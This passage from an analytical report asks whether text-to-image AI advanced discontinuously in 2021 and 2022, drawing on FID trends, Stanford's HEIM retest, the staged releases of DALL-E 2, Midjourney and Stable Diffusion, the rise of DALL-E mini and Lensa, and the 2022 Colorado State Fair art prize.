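DALL-E 2: ln(12.24 ÷ 10.39) ÷ 0.168 − 0.33 = 0.6 years

By the same method, Imagen was another 0.6 years early on the linear scale and 2.0 years early on the logarithmic scale. Together, the three steps put the best zero-shot model in May 2022 three to seven years ahead of the old rate. That is well short of AI Impacts' ten-year cut-off, but it is a lot for such a young field.

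### How far to trust the calculation

These figures mix two kinds of score. The trend above comes entirely from models trained on MS-COCO photographs, while the new scores are zero-shot, meaning the models had no such training. Training on the 80,000 MS-COCO photographs teaches a model what the test photographs tend to look like, which has a large effect on its score. LAFITE scored 8.12 with this training and 26.94 without it, and Parti scored 3.22 and 7.23. The formula therefore compares scores obtained under different conditions.

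Mixing them also produces implausible rankings. XMC-GAN's 9.33 beats DALL-E 2's 10.39, although XMC-GAN is more than a year older. Nichol and colleagues compared sample pictures side by side and found GLIDE's more realistic than those of earlier models, including XMC-GAN. Taken at face value, the trained scores show a jump about as large as GLIDE's in January 2021, with XMC-GAN, a model few people outside the field have heard of.

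OpenAI's later papers give DALL-E 1 an FID score of about 28, but Saharia and colleagues list 17.89 without explaining the difference. The original paper by Ramesh and colleagues puts DALL-E 1 within two points of the best earlier model, which is inconsistent with a score of 28 because DF-GAN's published score was 21.42. The most likely reason is that OpenAI recalculated the older models' scores. It also cropped the test photographs to a square, whereas most earlier researchers had squeezed them, and FID is sensitive to such differences.

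Whatever its exact value, the FID score hardly reflected the improvement from DF-GAN to DALL-E 1, which judges saw at once. Ramesh and colleagues suspected that DALL-E 1's blurriness was the cause. When they slightly blurred both the real photographs and every model's pictures, DALL-E 1 led by about six points. So part of GLIDE's apparent leap in FID may be progress that DALL-E 1 had already made, but which didn't show in its score because its pictures were blurry.

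The result for GLIDE changes a good deal with the choice of trend and starting point:

| Trend | Starting point | Years early, linear | Years early, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnGAN to DF-GAN | DALL-E 1 at 28 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| AttnGAN to DF-GAN | DALL-E 1 at 17.89 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| AttnGAN to DF-GAN | DF-GAN at 21.42 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Zero-shot models only, DALL-E 1 to LAFITE | LAFITE at 26.94 | 11.5 | 17.0 |

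The bottom row gives some support to the view that there was a discontinuity. It compares zero-shot scores only with other zero-shot scores, which is fairer, and the result is above ten years. But the underlying trend covers only ten months, in which the best score improved by about one point, and one of its endpoints is a rounded number. If DALL-E 1's true score was 28.5, the linear result falls to about 8 years, and if it was 27.5, the result rises to about 22. The trend is not clear enough to make the jump robust in AI Impacts' sense.

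So we can't tell from FID whether GLIDE deserves the label. The trends that cover several years all put it well below ten, and I wouldn't draw a stronger conclusion from any of the figures.

 The order of the steps is more secure, since DALL-E 2's comes out smaller than GLIDE's in every version.

### Stanford's retest

In *Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*, Lee, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023), a group led from Stanford University, tested 26 models under the same conditions, which the laboratories' own comparisons had not done. Their benchmark, HEIM, uses 62 sets of prompts to cover 12 aspects of performance, including realism, beauty, bias and speed. For the human ratings, at least five crowd workers rated each picture, with at least 100 pictures for each aspect.

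Each model's summary score is its win rate, the chance that it does better than another model picked at random from the 26. The three models that matter most here are DALL-E mini (the open imitation of DALL-E 1), Stable Diffusion 1.4, and DALL-E 2.

| Aspect | DALL-E mini | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | DALL-E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the caption | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Realism | 0.28 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
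| Beauty | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Originality | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Reasoning (counts, positions) | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Speed | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.36 |

The programs that reached the public in 2022 made far more realistic images than the imitation of DALL-E 1 and matched captions far better. The capability available to the public therefore seems to have risen steeply that year, even though OpenAI's own tests show little change at the frontier between GLIDE and DALL-E 2. HEIM can't confirm OpenAI's result because it includes neither GLIDE nor DALL-E 1. It also leaves out Imagen and Midjourney.

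A win rate shows how often a model beats the others, not by how much, and it depends on which models are compared. More than half of the models here are Stable Diffusion or its variants. DALL-E 2's realism score of 1.00 means only that it beat the other 25 models. On a five-point scale, people rated real photographs 4.48 for realism on average, and no model scored above 3. DALL-E 2 also led on reasoning, but it got only 47.2% right on one set of prompts about objects, counts and positions.

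Surprisingly, DALL-E mini scored higher than Stable Diffusion for beauty and originality. Lee and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from these two aspects, because crowd workers' tastes vary and may differ from those of professional artists. Still, the result suggests that a picture can be appealing even if it is unconvincing as a photograph, which fits DALL-E mini's success with memes.

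HEIM also compared FID with human ratings of realism. Across the models, the correlation was 0.59, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring it gives 0.35, so differences in FID account for only about a third of the variation in the ratings. The automatic score for beauty had a weaker correlation, at 0.39. A fall in FID from 28 to 12 probably still indicates more realistic images, but a difference of two points between good models may not.

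Later comparisons don't extend the series. *Imagen 3* (2024) ranks models by Elo ratings from side-by-side human choices and reuses the 200 DrawBench prompts, but it compares newer systems such as DALL-E 3 and Midjourney v6. It includes no 2022 model, so readers can't use its ratings to judge how far ahead of its time GLIDE or DALL-E 2 was. The 2026 studies of FID by Chen and by Yang and colleagues are about the measure itself, not about 2021 and 2022.

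### Speed and cost

Image generation also became faster. Nichol and colleagues report that GLIDE, without optimization, took 15 seconds to make one picture on a single A100, a powerful data-centre chip. Lee and colleagues measured about 2 seconds for Stable Diffusion, which was published eight months later and makes pictures with four times as many pixels. The two teams may have used different hardware, so the comparison is approximate, but it suggests that waiting times fell by a factor of about seven.

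The cost of a picture depends on how long the chip takes to generate it. At a hypothetical rental price of $2 an hour, 15 seconds would cost about 0.8 cents and 2 seconds about 0.1 cents. Either cost is trivial for one picture, but people usually make more than one, and the difference would matter to a company offering free trials to a million users.

The number of attempts needed for a good picture may have fallen even faster. DALL-E 1 generated 512 candidates per caption. Ramesh and colleagues found that the first 32 brought most of the benefit, but that still meant 32 attempts for each picture worth keeping. GLIDE beat DALL-E 1's selected pictures with a single attempt.

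None of this can be used to measure a discontinuity in years, because there is no earlier series of prices or times at a fixed quality to compare it with. Diffusion models were slower than adversarial networks, which make a picture in one pass. GigaGAN, an adversarial network from 2023, took 0.14 seconds in HEIM. Stable Diffusion combined a short wait with realism that only a few of the 26 models beat.

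## Who could use which image generator, and when

The public could use AI image generators before 2022, but not the best ones. For most of 2021, people outside the laboratories were turning sentences into pictures with free programs, and by the spring of 2022 they had used one method alone more than 10 million times. OpenAI kept DALL-E 1 and the full version of GLIDE to itself, and the public got nothing clearly better than DALL-E 1 until the summer of 2022.

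### What OpenAI held back

OpenAI announced DALL-E 1 in January 2021 but never released a program that could turn a caption into a picture. The code package on the model's public page, OpenAI's *DALL-E*, contains only the network that compresses a picture into a grid of tokens and turns the grid back into a slightly blurred copy. The page states that the transformer, which picks tokens to match a caption, "is not part of this code release".

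In December 2021, OpenAI published a working GLIDE model, but not the full one that had beaten DALL-E 1. Nichol and colleagues worried that the full model could produce realistic fakes and let unskilled people make convincing edits to real photographs. They wrote that releasing it without safeguards would greatly reduce the skill needed to make disinformation and deepfakes. They also thought it could spread the biases in its training data.

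For the public version of GLIDE, OpenAI collected several hundred million captioned images from the internet and removed those showing people, violent objects or two hate symbols, the swastika and the Confederate flag. To find the people, it labelled several thousand images, trained a classifier on them, and set it to miss fewer than 1% of pictures with people in them. The classifier missed none in a check of 1,024 more images. About 67 million image-caption pairs remained, according to OpenAI's model card (a short document on a model's uses and limits). OpenAI used these pairs to train the 300-million-parameter model it released, GLIDE (filtered).

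GLIDE (filtered) was therefore smaller and trained on less varied data. To separate the effects of these changes, Nichol and colleagues trained another small model on the full dataset and compared sample pictures from all three. Both small models often gave objects the wrong attributes and did worse than the large model when a prompt called for a particular arrangement of blocks. The two models trained on the full dataset were much better at unusual combinations, such as a hedgehog using a calculator. GLIDE (filtered) also drew subjects unrelated to the filters, such as an orange triangle and a recycling symbol, less faithfully than the other small model, probably because it was trained on fewer pictures.

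OpenAI published no quality scores for GLIDE (filtered), explaining that most of its tests used prompts that often called for people. The Elo ratings described earlier show the effect of size alone, because the small model in that test was trained on the full dataset. Based on those ratings, people would choose the full model's picture over the small model's about 65% of the time for realism and 60% for matching the caption, with guidance on. The public version was also trained on filtered data, so it presumably fell further behind.

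Even specialists couldn't get the full models. Crowson, Biderman and colleagues (2022) write in *VQGAN-CLIP* that they asked to study DALL-E 1 and GLIDE, but the developers refused. They complained that outsiders had "no verifiable evidence for the existence or performance" of either model beyond the word of OpenAI's employees. DALL-E 2 soon made it hard to believe that OpenAI had invented its results. But for most of 2021, outsiders judging the state of the art had to rely on a paper and the pictures the company chose to show.

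### What people used in 2021

OpenAI had nevertheless given away an important part. Around the time it announced DALL-E 1, it released CLIP, the network that scores how well a picture matches a text. Hobbyists and independent researchers realized that they could use CLIP's scores to steer an image generator that knew nothing about language. Crowson and colleagues combined it with VQGAN, an existing adversarial network, and made the method public in April 2021. VQGAN-CLIP works like this:

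1. The program starts with random numbers in the format that VQGAN turns into pictures.
2. It makes many altered copies of the resulting picture, some cropped, some flipped, some with the colours shifted, and CLIP scores each copy against the prompt.
3. It works out which small changes to the numbers would raise the average score, and makes them.
4. It repeats the last two steps, 400 times in the published experiments.

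CLIP's response to any single picture is erratic, so the method averages its responses to the altered copies. Nobody had to train anything because both networks already existed. Together they had 227 million parameters, about a fiftieth as many as DALL-E 1.

Most people who experimented with the method did so in a notebook, a web page with blocks of code that run on a remote computer. Google's notebook service, Colab, provided free access to a suitable chip, and Crowson and colleagues deliberately kept their program small enough to fit on it. Based on casual conversations with users, they reported that notebooks were popular with people who didn't consider themselves programmers or computer scientists. Beginners still had to be willing to open a page full of code and run it.

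The waiting time is less clear. Crowson and colleagues write that a picture took less than three minutes in Colab, but their own tests took 188 seconds on a V100, a fast data-centre chip, and 935 seconds on a K80, which they describe as the largest chip easily available with a free account. Someone using the free service may therefore have waited between three minutes and a quarter of an hour for each picture. Users mostly improved their pictures by rewording the prompt and trying again, and five attempts at the slower speed would take nearly 80 minutes. Five attempts with Stable Diffusion, on much better hardware, would later take about 10 seconds.

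More than a dozen commercial apps and websites let people use VQGAN-CLIP by typing a prompt, without running any code. They included NightCafe and Wombo Art, the service behind the phone app Dream. Crowson and colleagues put their combined total at over 10 million uses by the spring of 2022, or roughly 27,000 a day over the year since April 2021. The figure counts uses, not people, so a few frequent users could account for a large part of it.

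Users' pictures appeared on the covers of academic journals and in galleries. Some sold for thousands of dollars, and people bought more than 500 NFTs (digital certificates of ownership) of images made with the method. If AI pictures had to reach a certain quality to be useful, some kinds of art had reached it in 2021.

These tools may also have been better than the model OpenAI had released. Crowson and colleagues asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how well pictures matched 12 prompts. The competing systems were GLIDE (filtered), run in two ways, and minDALL-E, an independent imitation of DALL-E 1 that is separate from DALL-E mini.

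| Model | Average rating |
|---|---|
| VQGAN-CLIP | 4.6 |
| GLIDE (filtered), guided by CLIP | 3.3 |
| minDALL-E | 2.7 |
| GLIDE (filtered), with the guidance described earlier | 2.3 |

The test favoured the competitors in one way, because the researchers used the best of five pictures from each of them but only the first from VQGAN-CLIP. But they were testing their own method on prompts they had chosen, many of them artistic, such as a futuristic city in synthwave style. Their conclusion that it outperformed "DALL-E and GLIDE" goes too far, because they had tested only substitutes for the models that OpenAI withheld. The result is much better evidence about the tools available to the public. Someone who wanted a painting or a drawing in early 2022 was probably better off with VQGAN-CLIP, the hobbyists' tool, than with OpenAI's public model.

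Nichol and colleagues had seen hints of this before the release, when they plugged GLIDE (filtered) into a publicly available CLIP-guided program to check whether the combination would be dangerous. The combination could make face-like objects, but the program's usual diffusion model, which was also public, often made more recognizable pictures. They wrote that these results exposed a limitation of their filtering. The comparison also suggests that GLIDE (filtered) gave the public little that was new.

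Few people seem to have used the small GLIDE model, though The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, pointed out that anyone could try it through Colab. Replicate, a site that hosts models, lists 18,600 total runs for one version, *pyglide*, at about 4 cents each, with a warning that many prompts "simply can't work" because OpenAI had removed all humans from the training data. That is one host's total, so we can't compare it directly with the 10 million uses of VQGAN-CLIP, but the difference is very large.

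Outsiders could read how GLIDE worked but would have struggled to rebuild it. Its developers told Crowson and colleagues that even the small version had taken the equivalent of 400 days to train on a single A100 chip. Crowson and colleagues estimated that computing on that scale cost tens of thousands of dollars. The full model was more than ten times larger than the small version.

### How access widened in 2022

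OpenAI opened DALL-E 2 by staged release, meaning that it admitted successively larger groups of users.

| From | Who could use DALL-E 2 | Pictures made |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | About 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users | 3 million in total by 18 May |
| 18 May | Up to 1,000 more people each week | |
| 20 July | 1 million more people, by invitation over several weeks | |
| 28 September | Anyone; over 1.5 million users by then | Over 2 million a day |
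| 3 November | Anyone, and developers could build it into their own apps; over 3 million users | Over 4 million a day |

The figure of 200 comes from OpenAI's 2022 announcement *DALL·E now available without waitlist*. Analytics India Magazine's *Why is OpenAI slow in releasing its innovation to public* gave a limit of 400, made up of 200 OpenAI employees, 165 "company friends", ten creatives and a few researchers. The two figures agree if OpenAI left out its own staff, but by the magazine's count, most of the outsiders were board members, people from Microsoft, and employees' friends and relatives.

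This small group of users had made over 3 million images by 18 May, about six weeks after the first of them got access, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022). Even with 1,000 users, that would average over 3,000 images each.

OpenAI said it was going slowly to learn how people misused the program. Analytics India Magazine reported that the limit kept the number of pictures low enough for staff to review them. According to Jang, less than 0.05% of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly were flagged as possible violations of the rules, and reviewers confirmed about 30% of those. Even if users had downloaded or shared all 3 million images, fewer than 1,500 would have been flagged and at most about 450 confirmed as violations. The company had also asked users not to share realistic pictures containing faces, so we can't tell from this low rate what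 would have happened without any rules.

DALL-E users still faced a daily limit after they came off the waiting list. In *First impressions of DALL-E, generating images from text*, Willison (2022) wrote that he got access in June and could generate 50 images a day, which he usually used up by lunchtime.

When OpenAI opened DALL-E 2 to more users on 20 July 2022, it also gave users full rights to sell their pictures, including any they had made earlier (*DALL·E now available in beta*, 2022). It introduced prices at the same time. New users got 50 free prompts in the first month and 15 in each later month, with four pictures per prompt, and could buy 115 more prompts for $15, or about 3 cents a picture. These terms made DALL-E 2 much more useful to illustrators who wanted to use it for paid work, although the model itself had not improved.

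OpenAI dropped the waiting list for DALL-E 2 on 28 September, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI removes waitlist for DALL-E 2, its powerful text-to-image AI generator* (2022). The company credited better safety filters. VentureBeat noted that a growing number of start-ups offered more accessible generators, and competition may well have hastened the decision.

These counts don't show when people began to want DALL-E 2. OpenAI gained a million users in the summer because it invited a million people, and it could have done so earlier or later. In September, 1.5 million users made 2 million pictures a day, which is about 1.3 each, or one four-picture prompt every three days. By November, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022), both numbers had doubled, so the average was the same. A minority probably used DALL-E 2 heavily while most people tried it now and then.

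DALL-E 2 drew attention well before most people could use it. Platformer's *How DALL-E could power a creative revolution* describes threads of DALL-E 2 pictures "taking over" its writer's Twitter timeline for weeks, when OpenAI put the number of users in the low thousands. A technology reporter's timeline isn't typical, but many people were clearly reacting to pictures they had no way of making, which fits the capability account.

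It also fits a version of the visibility account in which seeing the pictures matters more than using the generator. GLIDE's best pictures had been public since December, but in a research paper, and OpenAI had picked them. With DALL-E 2, a few hundred people could enter any prompt they or their followers thought of and post the result. DALL-E 2's pictures were also larger and more varied than GLIDE's, so the wider interest could have come from the pictures, the people spreading them, or both.

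Midjourney opened much faster. The company had run early versions for a limited group on the chat platform Discord since the first months of 2022. According to Vice, its chief executive, David Holz, told users in the second week of July that "for the next 24 hours" the company would try to let everyone in. The open beta began on 12 July. Later that month, Holz told The Decoder that the company had several hundred thousand customers and made millions of images a day on about 10,000 servers. The Decoder put the number of active users at about one million. Midjourney had about ten employees at the time.

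OpenAI was only starting to send out its million invitations to DALL-E 2 that month. At the rate it had announced in May, it would have admitted fewer than 10,000 people from the waiting list by 20 July, though it had hoped to speed up. So Midjourney very likely had many more users than DALL-E 2, even though The Decoder judged Midjourney's pictures less detailed and consistent, and much less convincing as photographs. Midjourney was good at attractive artistic images. It was also cheaper than DALL-E 2, at $10 a month for 200 prompts, or a little over 1 cent a picture.

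Midjourney introduced the third version of its model at about the same time as the open beta, and The Decoder's first impression was of a significant improvement. Access may seem to have mattered more than quality, but both were changing. Limited computing power also affected the timing of access. Asked about AI for everyone, Holz said there weren't enough computers.

Stable Diffusion followed in August with open weights, meaning that Stability AI published the trained parameters and anyone with suitable hardware could run the model, with no waiting list or charge per picture. Inverse called the need for a powerful enough computer an "admittedly steep" barrier, but people without one could use websites that ran the model for them. Nobody can reliably count its users, because Stability AI doesn't receive data from copies on people's own computers.

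Putting the dates side by side gives a rough measure of how far the public was behind.

| Date | Best systems that laboratories had described | Best systems open to the public |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | DALL-E 1 | VQGAN-CLIP, the first DALL-E mini |
| January 2022 | GLIDE | VQGAN-CLIP and similar tools |
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2, Imagen, Parti | VQGAN-CLIP, an improved DALL-E mini |
| Late July 2022 | DALL-E 2, Imagen, Parti | Midjourney |
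| October 2022 | DALL-E 2, Imagen, Parti | DALL-E 2, Midjourney, Stable Diffusion |

In June 2022, the public's tools for making realistic pictures were roughly at the level of DALL-E 1, from January 2021, and perhaps below it. By the end of September, anyone could use DALL-E 2, from April 2022. The public therefore saw about 15 months of frontier progress in roughly three months. The delayed release made progress look much faster than it was, but it held back months of progress rather than the many years that some accounts suggest. Those 15 months were also unusually good for research and included GLIDE, the biggest measured improvement of the period.

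### DALL-E mini's ten quiet months

DALL-E mini is the best available test of whether access or quality drew public attention, because it stayed open to everyone while its pictures improved. Boris Dayma's team put a public demonstration online in July 2021, but the program became famous only in June 2022. If access were enough to attract attention, people should have noticed the program soon after the demonstration went online.

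The first version of DALL-E Mini was weak. Weights & Biases' *DALL-E Mini Explained*, the team's own report, describes a model 27 times smaller than DALL-E 1. The team trained it in three days on about 15 million captioned images, for less than $200 of computing (not counting experiments). It made 128 pictures for each prompt, and the best eight were selected using CLIP. The team wrote that DALL-E 1's pictures were of "much higher quality", that faces and people came out wrong, and that animals usually looked unrealistic. Results were hard to predict. The model could draw a logo of an armchair in the shape of an avocado, but a request for "a logo of a computer" produced nothing relevant.

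Dayma kept working on it. Weights & Biases' *DALL·E Mega*, a training log from April to June 2022, records a much larger model trained on 256 chips, up from eight for the first version. One reader's impression was that it had "blown past" the original DALL-E. *Text-to-Image Goes Viral*, an account of the craze, says the training set had grown to 30 million captioned images. It dates the explosion of interest to early June, after upgrades to picture quality, and cites a figure of about 50,000 images a day.

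Dayma attributed the timing to the model's quality. He told Al-Sibai, in *The Creator of That Viral Image Generating AI Loves All Your Weird*, that the first version was "not that great" and managed only simple prompts, such as a beach under the sunset. Its early audience came mostly from the AI community. He kept improving it until, he guessed, it reached a certain level of quality and spread. In MPR News' *When machine learning meets surrealist art meets Reddit, you get DALL-E mini*, he called this "a viral threshold", but he also credited an audience that had grown wide enough. Developers tend to credit their own improvements, so his mention of the audience makes his account somewhat more credible.

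The improved program was still far behind the systems that laboratories were keeping closed. In Stanford's later tests, DALL-E 2 scored far higher on realism. BBC Science Focus' *Dall-E mini* described celebrities and cartoon characters as blobs that vaguely resembled the originals. Dayma said the program was prone to mistakes because it compresses each picture into a very short sequence of numbers, which also makes it quick to train. He said the model was equally good or bad at everything, but people notice mistakes in a face at once and overlook them in a tree or the Moon.

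That remark is useful for the threshold account because it means no single level of quality is good enough for every picture. An error that would ruin a portrait can go unnoticed in a landscape and may even help a joke. Daily Dot thought DALL-E 2's pictures looked better but DALL-E mini's suited Twitter's audience more, and traced the craze to a thread of nightmarish pictures of the Queen on 4 June. That was the weekend of her Platinum Jubilee, so the timing may have been partly luck.

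VQGAN-CLIP had been free for longer than DALL-E mini and could imitate a painter's style, but it never became a source of memes on this scale. The DALL-E mini team described the VQGAN-CLIP approach as slower and mostly good for artistic images, which might be unrealistic. A meme of Darth Vader ice fishing depends on viewers recognizing the scene at a glance. By June 2022, DALL-E mini could apparently make such a scene recognizable, even if Vader's outline was smudged.

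The problem with treating this as evidence for a threshold is that some of DALL-E mini's users were probably looking for DALL-E 2, which appeared in April, just as Dayma was training his larger model. DALL-E 2's pictures were all over Twitter, but almost nobody could use it, while DALL-E mini was free and had nearly the same name. TechRadar's *DALL-E enters beta and will invite a million new users* described DALL-E mini as what people had to make do with until they got access to DALL-E 2. OpenAI eventually asked Dayma to change the name, and DALL-E mini became Craiyon.

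The programs also had different rules. When OpenAI opened its beta in July, it rejected attempts to depict public figures, while BBC Science Focus reported that DALL-E mini would accept any prompt. Many of the best-known jokes put a celebrity somewhere absurd, so DALL-E mini would have been the better choice for them even if everyone had had access to both programs. Because it lacked filters, people also used it to make racist and extremely violent pictures.

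Dayma told BBC Science Focus that whenever he made the program more efficient, more traffic arrived and he could never keep up. The figure of 50,000 images a day therefore reflects what his servers could handle, and demand was higher.

Monthly visitor numbers for NightCafe and Wombo in the spring of 2022 would help separate the causes of the craze. If publicity for DALL-E 2 was enough, those services should have grown at the same time, even without upgrades. If only DALL-E mini took off, its better pictures were probably necessary. The ten quiet months are good evidence that access alone didn't produce the craze, but weaker evidence that picture quality did. They don't show whether the best image generators improved suddenly, because DALL-E mini was far behind them.

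### Lensa and a model that was already public

Lensa, a photo-editing app from Prisma Labs, added a feature called Magic Avatars in November 2022. Users uploaded ten to twenty selfies, paid a few dollars, and received portraits of themselves as astronauts, fairies or anime characters. Within weeks the portraits had spread widely on social media, and artists were objecting to how developers had trained the underlying model, Stable Diffusion, which had been public since August.

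Stable Diffusion was free in late summer, but the avatars did not spread until November, which suggests that the weights alone were not enough for a mass audience. People who wanted to use the model in late summer had to install it or find a website, and then learn to write a good prompt. Lensa put it in a phone app that many people already had, and no prompt was needed. Millions of people could therefore do more in November without a new image generator. This supports a broad version of the visibility account, in which access includes not needing skill as well as not having to join a waiting list.

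Stable Diffusion as released had no information about what a particular customer looked like, so Lensa had to train a copy of the model further on that person's selfies. Good ways of doing this were very new. Google researchers had described one, DreamBooth, in August 2022, and programmers adapted it to Stable Diffusion soon afterwards. The ability to make a recognizable portrait of an ordinary person in any style was therefore new that year, and part of the wait between August and November was the time it took to turn a research method into a product.

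People are also especially inclined to share flattering pictures of themselves, and every avatar they posted advertised the app to their friends. By November people had been hearing about AI art for months, which must have made the app easier to understand and sell. The app, the new training method and the subject all came together, so their separate effects can't be measured from Lensa alone. But its popularity does show that a model could be free to everyone for three months without reaching most of its eventual audience.

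## The Colorado State Fair prize and the press coverage of 2022

In late August 2022, a picture made with Midjourney won first prize for digital art at the Colorado State Fair in Pueblo. Many artists were furious, and within a week the prize was national news. Some people took it as a sign that machines had suddenly caught up with artists. The competition is also a rare case in which judges assessed an AI picture without knowing that it was one.

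### How Allen made the picture

Jason Allen, 39, ran a tabletop game company and commissioned artists for it. He was curious how the new image generators compared with those artists, according to Roose (2022), in *An A.I.-Generated Picture Won an Art Prize. Artists Aren't Happy*. That summer he got an invitation to the Discord server where people were testing Midjourney, and he was soon making hundreds of pictures. With the fair coming up, he thought a contest would be a good way to show people what the program could do. He had never entered an art competition, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service.

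Hyperallergic's *AI Beats Out Human Artists at Art Competition* gives his starting idea as "a Victorian-style woman in a frilly dress wearing a space helmet". The most detailed description of what he did next is in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a court filing that draws on Allen's own letters:

1. He typed in a prompt, and Midjourney returned a grid of four pictures. He did this at least 624 times.
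2. He picked one picture and asked for variations, which gave him four more in a similar style and composition.
3. He accepted one of these and enlarged it in Midjourney.
4. He used Photoshop to fix flaws and adjust cosmetic details.
5. He enlarged the result again with Gigapixel AI, a separate program.

A local shop then printed the picture on canvas. Allen said the work took over 80 hours, or a little under eight minutes for each of his 624 prompts. At Midjourney's price of $10 for 200 prompts, they would have cost about $31. According to press reports, he made about 900 pictures, but 624 prompts at four pictures each would give nearly 2,500, so he was probably counting only some of them.

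Hyperallergic also reports that Allen compiled an "encyclopedia" to train Midjourney on the work of more than 700 artists. Midjourney's customers could only type prompts and adjust settings, so he more likely made a list of artists' names and tried them in his prompts. He said he was looking for the best combination of artists.

Allen entered his three favourite pictures, paying $11 for each, and offered them for sale at $750 apiece, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Art Made With Artificial Intelligence Wins at State Fair*. "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial", or "Space Opera Theater", won the $300 prize. It shows figures in flowing dresses in a baroque hall, looking out through a huge round opening at a sunlit landscape.

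### What the judges knew

Allen submitted the picture under the name "Jason M. Allen via Midjourney". The label was honest, but it only helped people who knew what Midjourney was. According to a news report reposted on postonnews.pages.dev, when officials asked what materials he had used, he answered only that he used Midjourney, and nobody seems to have asked for details.

The two judges, Dagny McKinley and Cal Duran, didn't know that Midjourney was an AI program. Olga Robak, a spokeswoman for the state agriculture department, which oversees the fair, told Roose that Allen had disclosed enough. The rules didn't mention AI and allowed any "artistic practice that uses digital technology as part of the creative or presentation process". By 2 September, nobody had filed a formal complaint.

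Both judges said afterwards that they would have given Allen the prize even if they had known a machine had made the picture. That is weak evidence, since changing their minds in the middle of a public row would have been embarrassing. Their original decision is more informative because they did not know, so they could not have given the picture extra credit for its novelty or marked it down for being machine-made.

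McKinley told Hyperallergic that the story in the picture had drawn her in and made her want to "sit with it for a while". Duran told a local newspaper, the *Pueblo Chieftain*, that the uproar over the picture was itself "kind of remarkable".

Allen later applied to register the copyright, but the Copyright Office refused because he would not exclude the parts Midjourney had generated. He sued in 2024. Both sides have asked the federal court in Colorado to decide the case without a trial, and it was still pending in July 2026, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026).

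### What one prize can show

The prize is weak evidence of a jump in capability. The fair's art contests drew 596 entries that year, but Hyperallergic counted only 21 in Allen's category, and he competed in its division for "emerging" artists rather than professionals. CORDIS gives an even smaller field, with 15 pieces by ten other entrants. If Hyperallergic's count is right, Allen's three pictures made up a seventh of the field, so he would have had a one-in-seven chance of winning even if the judges had picked at random.

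Allen also chose his entries from a very large number of pictures. Suppose that only one Midjourney picture in 300 was good enough to win this category. Someone who made 900 pictures would still have a 95% chance of getting at least one. If only one in 3,000 was good enough, the chance would be about 26%. The prize is therefore weak evidence of the quality of a typical Midjourney picture. It also depended on Allen's ability to recognize a good picture.

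Allen's choice of image probably mattered more than his editing. The Copyright Office describes his changes as modest and says the Midjourney image remained "in substantial form" in the finished work. The office had a legal interest in saying so, but its filing also reproduces the two versions side by side. Allen could learn from each attempt, but the filing adds that nothing on record suggests his first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney handled the 624th.

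Newspapers also don't report on AI pictures that lose. Other people may have entered Midjourney pictures in small contests that summer and won nothing, and we would probably never have heard of them. Without knowing how many people entered such pictures, we can't work out how often one could beat human work.

Entrants to the fair's 2023 contest had to disclose any use of AI. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Art Made With A.I. Won a State Fair Last Year*, 19 of the 55 digital entries used it, and most of those won no top prize. There were so few prizes that most entries of any kind had to lose, so that result is weak evidence about AI. Allen's result is more informative, because he missed the top three despite another year of practice and, presumably, better software. His rivals had the same tools by then, and the judges may have become harder to impress, but luck may also have played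 a part in his first win.

The prize is better evidence for the threshold account, which holds that steadily improving pictures had become good enough to use. Two judges applying their usual standards preferred a picture from a publicly available tool to work by human artists. The subject probably helped. McKinley liked that the figures were facing away, toward another world. This pose also hid any malformed faces, so the picture could win without the quality that a portrait would have needed.

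Allen was also a customer whose choices matter to illustrators, since he had been paying artists for his games. He was astonished by what he could make himself, but Roose doesn't report that he stopped hiring artists. The $750 was an asking price, so it isn't evidence of a sale.

We can't tell from the prize when AI pictures became good enough to win. Hobbyists had already sold VQGAN-CLIP pictures for thousands of dollars, and one of those might have won a small category at a county fair in 2021. To detect a sudden change, we would need earlier AI entries that had lost to similar competition.

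### How the story spread

Allen announced the win on Midjourney's Discord server. In the post, which Boing Boing (2022) reprinted on 31 August, he said he had spent many weeks "fine tuning and curating" his images, and he named the programs he had used. On 30 August, a Twitter user posted a screenshot of the announcement with an angry comment. The tweet received almost 90,000 likes and 13,000 retweets, according to Hyperallergic.

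Roose interviewed Allen by phone the next day, and the *New York Times* published the story on 2 September. On 5 September, about a week after the picture appeared on a chat server, KETR, a public radio station in northeast Texas, covered the story in a morning broadcast, *Artists are unhappy with a man who submitted AI artwork* (2022).

The attention fairly clearly came from the controversy over the prize, which many artists felt Allen had won by cheating, rather than from a new ability to make pictures. Allen had finished the picture weeks before he saw the ribbon, and Midjourney had been open to everyone for seven weeks when the tweet appeared. However, Stable Diffusion's release the same month had probably made editors more interested in AI art.

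However, controversy depends partly on quality. If Allen's pictures had come last, he would have had nothing to announce and nobody would have been angry. The threshold account can explain why a story was possible, but not why it grew so large. Allen, who wanted to make a statement, drew much of the attention himself by refusing to apologize and by telling Roose, "Art is dead, dude. It's over. A.I. won. Humans lost."

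The dispute over the Colorado State Fair prize was the second of its kind that summer. The Decoder's *AI artwork wins art competition and artists are upset* connects the prize with earlier criticism of *The Atlantic* for using an AI image in a newsletter. Journalists were already writing about AI and artists' livelihoods, and the prize gave them a better example.

### How reporters described the technology

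The fuller reports made clear that AI art predated the prize. Roose wrote that it had "been around for years" and that the year's new tools had made it possible for "rank amateurs" to produce complex or photorealistic work. His explanation is close to the visibility account, but it also allows that the pictures had improved. Gizmodo's *The Winner of a Colorado Art Competition Used AI* assumed that readers had already been having fun with such programs "over the last few months".

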